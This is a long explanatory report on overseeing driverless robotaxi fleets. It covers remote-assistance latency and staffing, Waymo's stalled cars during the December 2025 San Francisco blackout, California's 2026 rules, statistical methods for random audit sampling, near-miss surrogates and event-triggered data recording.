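Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the company's own figures for its Philippine centres undermine the argument. San Francisco is about 11,000 kilometres from Manila, and light in an optical fibre takes roughly 55 milliseconds to travel that far. Distance alone therefore explains about half of the Philippine centres' extra 100 milliseconds of latency, which supports the office's reply. But a tenth of a second makes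 little difference to advice that takes seconds to prepare.

The office also cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. That threshold applies to someone who steers and brakes in real time. The office found no research or federal standard setting a comparable limit for remote assistance, where the time to answer matters more. Waymo came closest to disclosing that time. It wrote in its letter that the average time from request to advice, including transmission and the agent's work, is "a matter of seconds".

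All the companies say their vehicles drive safely when a request for help goes unanswered and ignore dangerous advice. Interiano, who signed Aurora's letter, wrote that a truck that gets no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote that even if its staff see outdated images, the robotaxi will not follow guidance that conflicts with reality.

The assurance about bad advice has at least one known exception, the school bus case. More generally, an ADS can check whether a suggested path runs into an object it has detected, but it often requests help because it cannot interpret something, such as an unusual sign or a police officer's gesture. It then has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation.

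### What remote assistants see

Remote assistants usually see more than video. Zoox's staff can see what the ADS detects and plans to do. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, report that Cruise, Motional and Zoox have shown interfaces with a simplified drawing of the road and the detected objects beside several video streams. The drawing helps an assistant understand the vehicle's plan, but it leaves out anything the ADS has missed, so the assistant has to spot those things in the video.

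Earlier research mostly concerned remote driving. Of the eight studies that Wolf and Diermeyer compare, five dealt with remote driving and three with remote assistance. In one of the five, Graf and Hussmann collected 80 kinds of information that a remote driver might need and reduced them to 20 essential ones. Gafert and colleagues later designed a headset display based on such requirements and had 16 people use it to drive a miniature vehicle.

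Wolf and Diermeyer asked nine experts to map the steps by which a vehicle hands a problem to a person and takes control back. The experts also rated how necessary 57 kinds of information were at each step. The researchers then built two versions of a display and tested them online with 36 people, who guided a car through about 50 metres of an American neighbourhood by clicking on photographs of the road. One version always showed the same information, and the other showed less while the car was driving itself. Participants rated how usable each version was and said which items they needed.

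This study is useful for designing a screen, but it doesn't establish how quickly an assistant understands a real scene. The participants worked with still photographs, had no network delay and dealt with the same situation twice. A working assistant may get a request from a vehicle at an unfamiliar junction with moving traffic. An overseer should therefore ask an operator for its own measurements of how long its assistants take and how often they are wrong for each type of request.

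Waymo's assistants work only on request. Requests range from checking whether a passenger has left a car clean to finding a path around an obstacle. Each exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool to take a request from another vehicle. Tesla's staff also cannot connect to a vehicle at will, because software assigns them to each one. As a result, no assistant follows one car long enough to notice that it keeps braking late or passing too close to cyclists.

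Records of these sessions cover only the occasions when the ADS was unsure, so trends in them are hard to interpret. If requests per mile fall after a software update, the ADS may have become more capable, or it may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Internal audits that draw only on these sessions don't resolve this. Tesla, for example, audits a random selection of its help requests, which can reveal poor answers but not cases where the vehicle should have requested help and didn't.

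### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes also request confirmation from a remote assistant before they go. Waymo had adopted these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion.

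Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and the company counted 1,593 stoppages there, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stoppage as a separate car. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed could appear in both totals.

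People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff struggled to reach the company and in one case waited almost an hour. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the city made contact only after Mayor Daniel Lurie called personally. Waymo later took full responsibility for the communication failures.

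Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the company resumed service a day later.

The reason the answers came late is less certain. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, sets out three possible causes: the mobile network failed, the cars rejected the advice they received, or the operator managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo blames the backlog in its published account. But according to LightSource, a company spokesperson had earlier said that the outage's effect on local connectivity delayed some confirmations, and CBS News reports that cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. The backlog and the network failure may both have contributed.

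Time-stamped records could show which explanation is correct. If the network failed, requests left the cars but reached the centre late or not at all. If there was a staffing backlog, requests arrived promptly but waited for an assistant. If the cars rejected the advice, replies reached them but they stayed where they were. Waymo holds these records, and the city has only fragments. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that San Francisco's own records could not fully show the effect on emergency response, so it had to combine them with the stoppage data that Waymo shared.

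Waymo did not readily share data on its stalled cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a state regulator's conference in January, the company's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. Waymo treated the number of stoppages as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for refusing to disclose the figure. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

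The blackout counts against the claim that vehicles drive safely without an answer. A car that waits in a junction for a reply has neither continued its trip nor moved out of the way. The cars may well have been safe in the narrow sense of not hitting anything, since the harm the city described was obstruction rather than collisions. Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that would rule out such stops. Under the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 system can reach a safe state by itself, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. Smith thinks a vehicle that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

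### How a queue of requests grows

A staff large enough for an ordinary day can fall behind within minutes when requests surge. If all 70 assistants Waymo has on duty could answer San Francisco's requests, and each request took 30 seconds, they would clear 140 requests a minute. They would easily keep up with 100 requests a minute. At 300 a minute, the backlog would grow by 160 every minute and reach 800 after five minutes. A car that joined the queue then would wait almost six minutes.

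The numbers other than the 70 are invented, and real queues are more complicated. If each car can have only one request open, the backlog cannot exceed the number of cars in the area, about 800. But some assistants were presumably busy with other cities, and not all are trained for every type of request. Stalled cars also blocked one another, as Smith observed, so answering requests in the order they arrived could give a car permission to move when it had no room.

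The company would need 150 assistants to keep up with 300 requests a minute at this pace. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. Waymo chose to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, and it told the March hearing that it had introduced a system for prioritising urgent problems. The software change reduces the load on assistants, but people then check fewer crossings, so an overseer should look at how the cars behave at dark signals afterwards.

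Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic events. Both views imply that an overseer should test the operator's capacity as well as its vehicles. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. An operator that has fixed the problem with dark signals can still be unprepared for the next event that affects many cars at once.

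At Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles, the reference fleet would have 23 assistants. They could clear 46 requests a minute, so requests would back up if more than about 5% of the fleet sent one every minute. An outside overseer could track this backlog without video. If each vehicle sent 100 bytes every ten seconds with its position, its time stopped and how long its request had been open, the whole fleet would need only 80 kilobits per second, a thousandth of one vehicle's uplink.

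### California's rules on the link and on latency

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the 2018 rules already required a communication link between the vehicle and remote staff, so the requirement was in force during the blackout.

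California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to deploy driverless vehicles to certify that each has a link for requesting remote support and reporting its location and status. The company must monitor the vehicle and the link continuously, with a redundant communications network. It must also describe which data it monitors, what the vehicle can do if the link fails or degrades, and who deals with a vehicle that has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

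Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service and that regulators had caused the problem by requiring a 5G connection. His first claim matches what the companies say about their vehicles. The second is harder to accept, at least for the 2026 rules. They require a communication link, but they do not specify 5G or require a vehicle to wait in the road when it loses contact. The company decides what the vehicle does in that case and has to explain it to the department.

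Most of the companies describe similar behaviour when a vehicle loses its connection. Waymo says its cars can continue driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, and Motional's vehicles move to or stay in a safe position and come to a controlled stop. Nuro says only that a vehicle that loses all connections will come to "a safe state". An overseer should ask where vehicles actually stopped after past connection failures.

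California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also cover deployment, requires a company's safety case to include the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and the remote assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The company must also describe how it tested that its operations can cope with these delays, and summarise its response times. Separately, it must explain how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available.

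These provisions require disclosure but do not limit latency or set a minimum number of staff. The average and maximum latency are also of limited use, because the average hides occasional long delays and the maximum may be a single outlier. More informative figures would be the delay that one request in a hundred exceeds and the share of requests answered within 30 seconds during the busiest hour of the year.

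From July 2026, the rules require companies that apply to test driverless cars to certify that staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The companies must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official. An official can time both responses without any data from the company.

The new monthly reports to the state on immobilised vehicles will cover only those that someone has to retrieve or drive, on the spot or remotely. Until now, according to the Assembly's paper, the department learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. The reports will still omit a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and leaves once an assistant answers. If the 63 retrievals were the only cases that met the definition during the blackout, the reports would have covered about 4% of the 1,593 stoppages.

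## Taking random samples of ordinary driving

Help requests, retrievals and reports of stalled cars all start when the software or a person notices something. A random audit sample consists of stretches of driving picked by chance, so it can also include mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

Random sampling also lets an overseer estimate a rate for the whole fleet. If reviewers check a random one in every 1,000 hours of driving, each event they find represents about 1,000 events on the road. They can't scale up clips that reached the overseer because the car braked hard or a passenger complained. Ten complaints about cars cutting off cyclists might reflect ten incidents or ten thousand. An operator can instead make a complete count of crashes, but not of mistakes it never noticed.

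### Drawing the sample

Each sample is a clip of fixed length, say 20 seconds. To review 0.1% of the reference fleet's driving, an overseer needs 12 hours of footage a day, which is 2,160 clips, or about two from each vehicle. Twelve one-hour recordings would contain as much footage but cover at most twelve vehicles. Reviewers should count an event only if it begins inside the clip. Counting every event that overlaps a clip would give a 10-second event one and a half times its proper chance of selection and make the estimated rate too high. Each vehicle can send its two compressed clips in about a minute on a good connection, so the main constraint is the reviewers' time.

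The overseer draws the clips from a list meant to cover all driving time, called the sampling frame. Driving missing from the frame cannot be sampled. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020) describes the frame for SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The researchers drew clips at random in proportion to each driver's hours, but only from driving above 5 miles an hour. That suits a study of distracted drivers, but the same cutoff for robotaxis would leave out the cars that sat at dark traffic signals in San Francisco.

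The earlier 100-Car study drew 20,000 six-second clips without using triggers, according to *What Can Be Predicted from Six Seconds of Driver Glances?* (2016). Its researchers first excluded the periods that contained crashes and near misses, because they wanted a sample of normal driving for comparison. An audit sample has to include those periods to measure how often crashes and near misses occur.

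A random sample of clips represents only the vehicles it was drawn from. *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) explains that SHRP 2 recruited about 3,140 drivers from a pool of volunteers and deliberately oversampled the youngest and oldest. Even a perfectly random sample of their trips would therefore not represent American drivers in general. Likewise, results from operators that volunteer for an audit don't apply to those that decline.

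Outsiders usually depend on the operator for the list of driving time from which to sample. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) used NHTSA's public file to count 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, but the file does not include miles driven, so the mileage had to come from the operator. An overseer can compare the operator's list with odometer readings, which would expose large omissions.

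The overseer should pick the times after the driving is done. If the operator knew them in advance, it could put its best staff on duty, and if it picked them itself afterwards, it could avoid embarrassing moments. Compressed recordings can stay on the vehicle for days, so it is easy to draw clips from the previous day's driving. Raw data last less than three hours, so the overseer's computer would have to draw raw clips every hour or two and tell the vehicle to keep them.

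Clips that are still missing after the vehicle returns to the depot should stay on the list as missing, because replacing them with clips from other times would bring back the bias towards places with good coverage. The overseer can then calculate how much the missing clips might affect the estimated event rate. If 5% of clips are missing and events are ten times as common in the missing driving as in the rest, the true rate is 45% higher than the estimate. With 1% missing, it is 9% higher.

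### What a year without events proves

Suppose that events of some kind happen independently of one another at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−rn). To find an upper bound, the overseer asks which rate would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of side effects that did not appear in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

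At 12 hours a day, reviewers of the reference fleet review 4,380 hours of driving in a year. If they find no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is one per 1,460 hours. The fleet drives 12,000 hours a day, so it could still be having about eight events every day.

A brief event that occurs once per 10,000 hours happens 1.2 times a day in this fleet, or 438 times a year. A year's sample would contain 0.438 of these events on average, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − e^(−0.438), or about 35%.

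| Share of driving reviewed | Hours a year | Bound if reviewers find nothing | Events a day at that bound | Chance of catching a once-per-10,000-hours event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 438 | One per 146 hours | 82 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 4,380 | One per 1,460 hours | 8 | 35% |
| 1% | 43,800 | One per 14,600 hours | 0.8 | 99% |

Random sampling works much better for common faults. If cars pass too close to cyclists once every 100 hours, a year's sample at 0.1% will contain about 44 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%.

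The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every event they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If the reviewers overlook one event in five, the 4,380 hours count as only 3,504, and the bound weakens to one event per 1,168 hours.

### Sampling risky driving more heavily

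An overseer can improve these odds with stratified sampling, which divides the driving into groups, called strata, and takes some clips from each. Risk-weighted sampling takes more clips from driving when trouble seems more likely, such as at school opening and closing times, in rain, and in the first days after a software update.

Suppose such driving makes up 10% of the reference fleet's hours, and the overseer spends half of the 4,380 review hours on it. If 80% of the once-per-10,000-hours events happen there, the chance of catching at least one in a year rises from 35% to 83%. If the overseer guessed wrong and all of them happen in the other 90% of driving, the chance falls to 22%. The overseer should therefore always take some clips from driving that nobody considers risky.

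The extra clips distort the overall rate unless the overseer corrects for them by weighting each event by the hours driven in its stratum divided by the hours reviewed there. In this example, each risky hour reviewed represents 200 hours of driving and each ordinary hour represents 1,800. If reviewers find eight events in risky driving and one in ordinary driving, the estimate for the year is 8 × 200 + 1 × 1,800, or 3,400 events. Without the weights, nine events in 0.1% of the driving would suggest 9,000. The single event in ordinary driving accounts for more than half of the weighted total, so finding none or two there would change the estimate a great deal.

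The 100-Car study took more clips from vehicles that had been in more conflicts, a form of risk weighting. Treating those clips as a plain random sample would give too much weight to the drivers who had the most conflicts.

### Clips that share a cause

The rule of three assumes that every hour is independent, but clips from one vehicle may share a misaligned camera, and clips from one junction may share the same faded lane markings. Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips from each vehicle or place and ρ measures how alike those clips are. Each vehicle in the reference fleet contributes about 788 clips a year. Even if ρ is only 0.001, the design effect is 1.8, so the 4,380 hours provide only as much information as about 2,450 independent hours, and the bound weakens to roughly one event per 820 hours.

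Consecutive moments are even more closely linked. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, invent a log of six successive decisions by a safety monitor that can override a car's planned move. As the car approaches another object, the monitor raises one false alarm and misses one real danger. Treating the six decisions as independent tests would exaggerate the evidence. They also show that when a log records failures but not their type, even an analyst who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Reviewers should therefore note whether a car braked needlessly or failed to brake.

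More vehicles do not solve the problem when they all run the same software. A thousand cars running one version in dry weather provide a lot of evidence about that version in dry weather, but very little about the next version or about driving in snow.

### Proving safety by miles driven

The same arithmetic shaped an older debate about whether test driving could prove that a self-driving vehicle was safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that developers could not prove safety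 this way before selling the vehicles.

Fleets have since grown enough to change part of that conclusion. At four million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, and it reports 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at Waymo's pace. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would take 11 billion miles, according to the RAND results in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019). Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone.

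It takes fewer miles to measure the rate of less severe crashes, or to detect a large difference from human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage for crashes in general. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. These results are strong for crashes, but they don't measure other failures, such as illegally passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance.

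Testers can also create rare situations instead of waiting for them. Salako and Muhammad describe importance sampling, in which a simulation produces dangerous situations more often than real traffic does. As in risk-weighted sampling, the analyst then weights the results back to their natural frequency. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source ADS in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known were a problem for this system. The accuracy of a crash rate from such a test depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches traffic on real streets. An outside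 tester also needs the company's cooperation to test a commercial ADS.

### Restarting the count after an update

*Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles already driven. On this view, an overseer must start counting again with every release. If the reference fleet gets new software every six weeks, reviewers see 504 hours of each version. If they find no events in that time, the upper bound on the rate is one per 168 hours, or 71 a day across the fleet.

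Waymo instead pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. It notes that most of the miles are recent. Pooling is reasonable for judging the fleet's overall record, but if last week's update made the cars worse at detecting cyclists, the older miles would hide the change.

As a compromise, an analyst can use Bayesian methods, stating in advance how confident they are in a system and then raising or lowering that confidence as new data arrive. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a car that keeps its software but moves from winter to summer driving. In the paper's example, the analyst starts out 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the analyst can be at least 84% confident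 that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 90%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more brings diminishing benefit.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for later work, though *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) had already proposed a related method for new versions. Updates are harder to handle than seasonal changes because weather records can support the claim that summer is safer, while the claim that new code is no worse than the old is often what the overseer wants to check. Someone other than the operator should therefore set the starting confidence, or at least examine the reasons for it.

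An operator can limit harm by giving a new version to a small part of the fleet first, while evidence builds up. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of a rollout to the failure-free driving so far. The overseer can take most of the audit clips from the updated vehicles during the rollout. A staged rollout doesn't reduce the hours that reviewers need, but it exposes fewer people to the new version in the meantime.

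### Whether near misses predict crashes

Researchers also call leading measures, such as near misses and hard braking, surrogate events. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. One freeway merge near San Francisco had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for Californian freeways.

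This is good evidence that hard braking can identify dangerous roads, but weaker evidence that it can rank operators or software versions, because the data came from human drivers and the link was far stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). An operator could also program its cars to brake more gently, which would reduce the count without necessarily making anyone safer.

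Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects that collections of near misses do not represent serious crashes. In one set of truck near misses, the truck driver did not try to avoid the danger in 1.5% of cases, compared with 44% in crashes that injured or killed someone. Researchers find near misses mostly through evasive manoeuvres, so they overlook drivers who never react, such as those who are asleep. An ADS that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't react either, so neither hard-braking counts nor time to collision reveals the error.

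An earlier study for NHTSA used the 100-Car data to argue that near misses can serve as a proxy for crashes, but Knipling points out that the study's own figures are mixed. The correlation between near misses and crashes was 0.99 for weather but only 0.18 for the events that triggered them. Drivers reacted in 95% of the near misses and 66% of the crashes.

More recent work supports a limited use of near misses. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 SHRP 2 near misses by severity and concluded that they are useful substitutes for crashes of high and moderate severity, but that the most extreme crashes need further research. Knipling also accepts that a specific kind of near miss may predict a specific kind of crash. For example, hard braking may predict rear-end collisions in traffic. For a robotaxi fleet, this means testing each kind of near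 miss against the crashes it is supposed to predict, and retesting when the software changes how the cars brake.

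## Recording and sending data when an event occurs

A year of random sampling at 0.1% has only about a one-in-three chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 hours. Operators therefore also use triggers, which are rules that run continuously on the vehicle and save data when a specific event occurs, such as hard braking or a sensor fault. A trigger can save every instance of a rare event across the fleet, but only if someone anticipated the event and the vehicle can detect it.

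### From the ring buffer to the upload

The cause of an event usually comes before the moment when anything looks wrong, so the vehicle has to be recording already. UN Regulation 160, the rule for crash recorders in ordinary cars that EUR-Lex publishes, defines capture as temporary storage that the recorder keeps updating, and an event as an occurrence that meets a trigger threshold. Self-driving vehicles use the same arrangement with far more data. Suppose the taxi brakes hard for the pedestrian beside the van:

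1. Ring buffer: the vehicle's storage already holds the last 2 hours and 47 minutes of raw data.
2. Trigger: a rule detects the braking and notes the time.
3. Time window: the vehicle protects the recording from 15 seconds before that time to 5 seconds after it, which is 20 GB of raw data.
4. Priority queue: software prepares a short alert, the object list and control commands, a compressed clip and the raw clip, and puts the most urgent first.
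5. Upload: the alert goes out immediately and the compressed clip follows. The raw clip waits for the depot, and the vehicle deletes it only after the server confirms receipt.

The length of the window determines which causes an investigator can find. Fifteen seconds at 10 metres per second covers the last 150 metres of the approach, but not the moment a camera got dirty ten minutes earlier. Protecting five minutes of raw data would take 300 GB, or 3% of the buffer, for every event. Keeping raw data for a few seconds and small records, such as object lists and fault codes, for an hour takes less storage.

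The queue must be able to interrupt an upload as well as reorder waiting items. A raw clip takes 33 minutes to send over a good uplink, and a crash alert stuck behind it would arrive too late to be useful.

Protected clips also take space from the ring buffer. A hundred raw clips fill 2 TB and shorten the buffer to 2 hours and 13 minutes. If a trigger fires too often, the vehicle must eventually refuse new clips or overwrite old ones. An overseer should therefore ask for a log of every time a trigger fired, including the times when the vehicle did not keep the clip. Without the log, the overseer cannot distinguish a vehicle that had 50 events from one that had 500 events but room for only 50 clips.

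### What can set off a trigger

The simplest triggers are physical thresholds for braking, steering or a sudden change in speed. They need little computing and do not depend on how the ADS interprets the scene, but they respond only to the vehicle's own motion. If a car weighing 2.2 tonnes hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the impact slows the car by about 0.3 metres per second. Gentle braking does the same in less than a second, so a threshold suited to crashes between cars would miss the collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a 2026 proposal to extend ordinary crash recorders to collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and to interventions by safety systems such as automatic emergency braking.

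The ADS can also report its own faults and uncertainty, such as a blocked sensor, an object it cannot classify or a request for help. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, lists some of the time-stamped flags that a DSSAD stores, including those for severe system failures and fallbacks that the system starts itself. These flags take up almost no space and can establish whether the ADS was driving at the time of a crash, which in Great Britain determines whether the company behind it is liable. But the ADS does not flag an error when it is highly confident in the wrong result.

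Comparing two models can reveal some of these confident mistakes. In the street scene described earlier, a small detection model missed a pedestrian whom a larger one detected, so a rule that saves data whenever two models disagree would have kept that scene. The second model is not used for driving, so it can be slower and check only one frame a second. A vehicle can also compare one model's results over time. If a pedestrian first appears in the object list at 20 metres although the cameras had a clear view from 40, the model probably missed them in the earlier frames. Someone still has to look at the clip to see which result was right, and two models trained on similar data may miss the same thing.

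People notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. A passenger can press a button, and a cyclist can complain. Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless vehicle appears to break a traffic law. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can then require sensor data and camera footage. It can also start an inquiry from a credible report on a public platform. An officer who does not stop the vehicle has up to 72 hours to send the notice, and by then the reference fleet's raw data would be long gone, though the compressed recordings, which last 18 days, might survive. A quick command to preserve the data is therefore more useful than a full complaint three days later.

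Finally, an operator can send the whole fleet a search that saves every clip matching a description. The vehicles can apply the search to new driving and, while parked, to the recordings they still hold. For the reference fleet, 18 days of compressed recordings amount to 216,000 hours of past driving, which the operator can search to check whether a newly discovered failure has happened before. A search that relies on the ADS's own detections will miss whatever the ADS missed, but a search can also select clips by place and time, such as every clip recorded near a school bus stop when a bus was due.

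### Reporting only changes

Triggers can also reduce the stream of small status messages. In send-on-change reporting, the receiver predicts the vehicle's state from the last message, and the vehicle runs the same prediction. The vehicle sends a new message only when

|x(t) − x̂(t)| > δ,

where x(t) is its actual state, x̂(t) is the predicted one and δ is the largest error the receiver will accept.

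Suppose the taxi reports that it is driving straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and δ is 5 metres. It sends nothing while it keeps that speed and direction. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its distance from the predicted position after t seconds is ½ × 2 × t², or t² metres. This distance reaches 5 metres after about 2.2 seconds, and the taxi then sends an update.

Silence then means that the vehicle is within 5 metres of where the receiver expects it to be, unless its modem has failed. If a car reports a stop at a dark traffic light and then sends nothing for ten minutes, it may have been blocking the junction all that time, or its modem may have failed. To let the receiver tell these cases apart, the vehicle must also send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals whether or not anything has changed. If each heartbeat includes the serial number of the latest report,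 the receiver can also tell when a report is missing and request it again.

How many missed heartbeats should raise an alarm depends on the network. If each vehicle sends one heartbeat every ten seconds, the reference fleet sends 4.32 million a day. If the network loses 5% of them at random, raising an alarm after three misses in a row would cause about 500 false alarms a day. Waiting for six misses would cut that to about two a month, but detecting a real failure would take a minute. Losses in real networks come in clusters, so an operator would have to set the number from its own records of lost heartbeats.

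Send-on-change reporting has other weaknesses. With a δ of 5 metres, an overseer cannot tell whether a car stopped before a crosswalk or on it. During an event like the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of cars change state at once, just when the network is least able to carry their messages. The reports also describe only what the vehicle measures. If the ADS fails to detect a school bus, its list of detected objects does not change, so the vehicle sends no report.

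### Triggers written into law

Triggers set by law matter more to an outside overseer than those an operator chooses, because they produce records that the company must keep or hand over. California and the UN have taken different approaches.

| Rule | Trigger | Data | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| California braking report | Speed falls by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Time, place, vehicle, type of object, its distance and closing speed, speed lost, hardest braking | Test vehicles |
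| California collision recorder | A collision | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before | Test and deployed vehicles |
| UN DSSAD | A triggering event, such as a collision | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after, plus vehicle motion and sensor data | Vehicles approved under the UN rules |

A car has to brake hard to meet California's thresholds. At just over 5 metres per second squared, it takes about 0.6 seconds to lose 3 metres per second. If the taxi stopped for the pedestrian at 6 metres per second squared, it would easily meet both thresholds, but on a street with a 25 mile-an-hour speed limit the company would not have to report the stop. The rule therefore leaves out many of the streets where robotaxis encounter pedestrians and cyclists.

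On faster roads, the reports could help detect needless braking, which can cause rear-end collisions. The company has to state what type of object the ADS braked for, and one option is "no recognized object". If the share of such events rises, the ADS may be braking for things that are not there. But the reports contain no images, so the department cannot check the company's answer against the scene. They also omit the software version, so the department would have to match each vehicle to its software by other means.

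A bigger gap is that the rules don't require regular braking reports once commercial service begins. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists hard braking among the state's new safety metrics. But California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires braking events only in the permit application, which must cover the previous 12 months. After that, the operator of a driverless fleet reports collisions, and reports immobilised vehicles and mileage every quarter. (Companies testing without drivers report immobilised vehicles monthly.)

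According to Mishra (2026), a company must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing before it can deploy light vehicles. The reference fleet, at 190 miles a day per vehicle, would cover that distance in about a quarter of a day. The state therefore receives braking data from testing, which covers fewer miles than deployment, and receives none from later software versions unless the company also runs them under a testing permit. The department can request data about a particular incident in a deployed fleet, but it must first learn of the incident some other way.

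The UN window is much shorter than California's before a collision, but it also covers the period afterward. At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels 210 metres in the seven seconds recorded on each side of the event. California sets no minimum for recording after a collision. That period can matter as much as the approach, as it did in 2023 when a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over.

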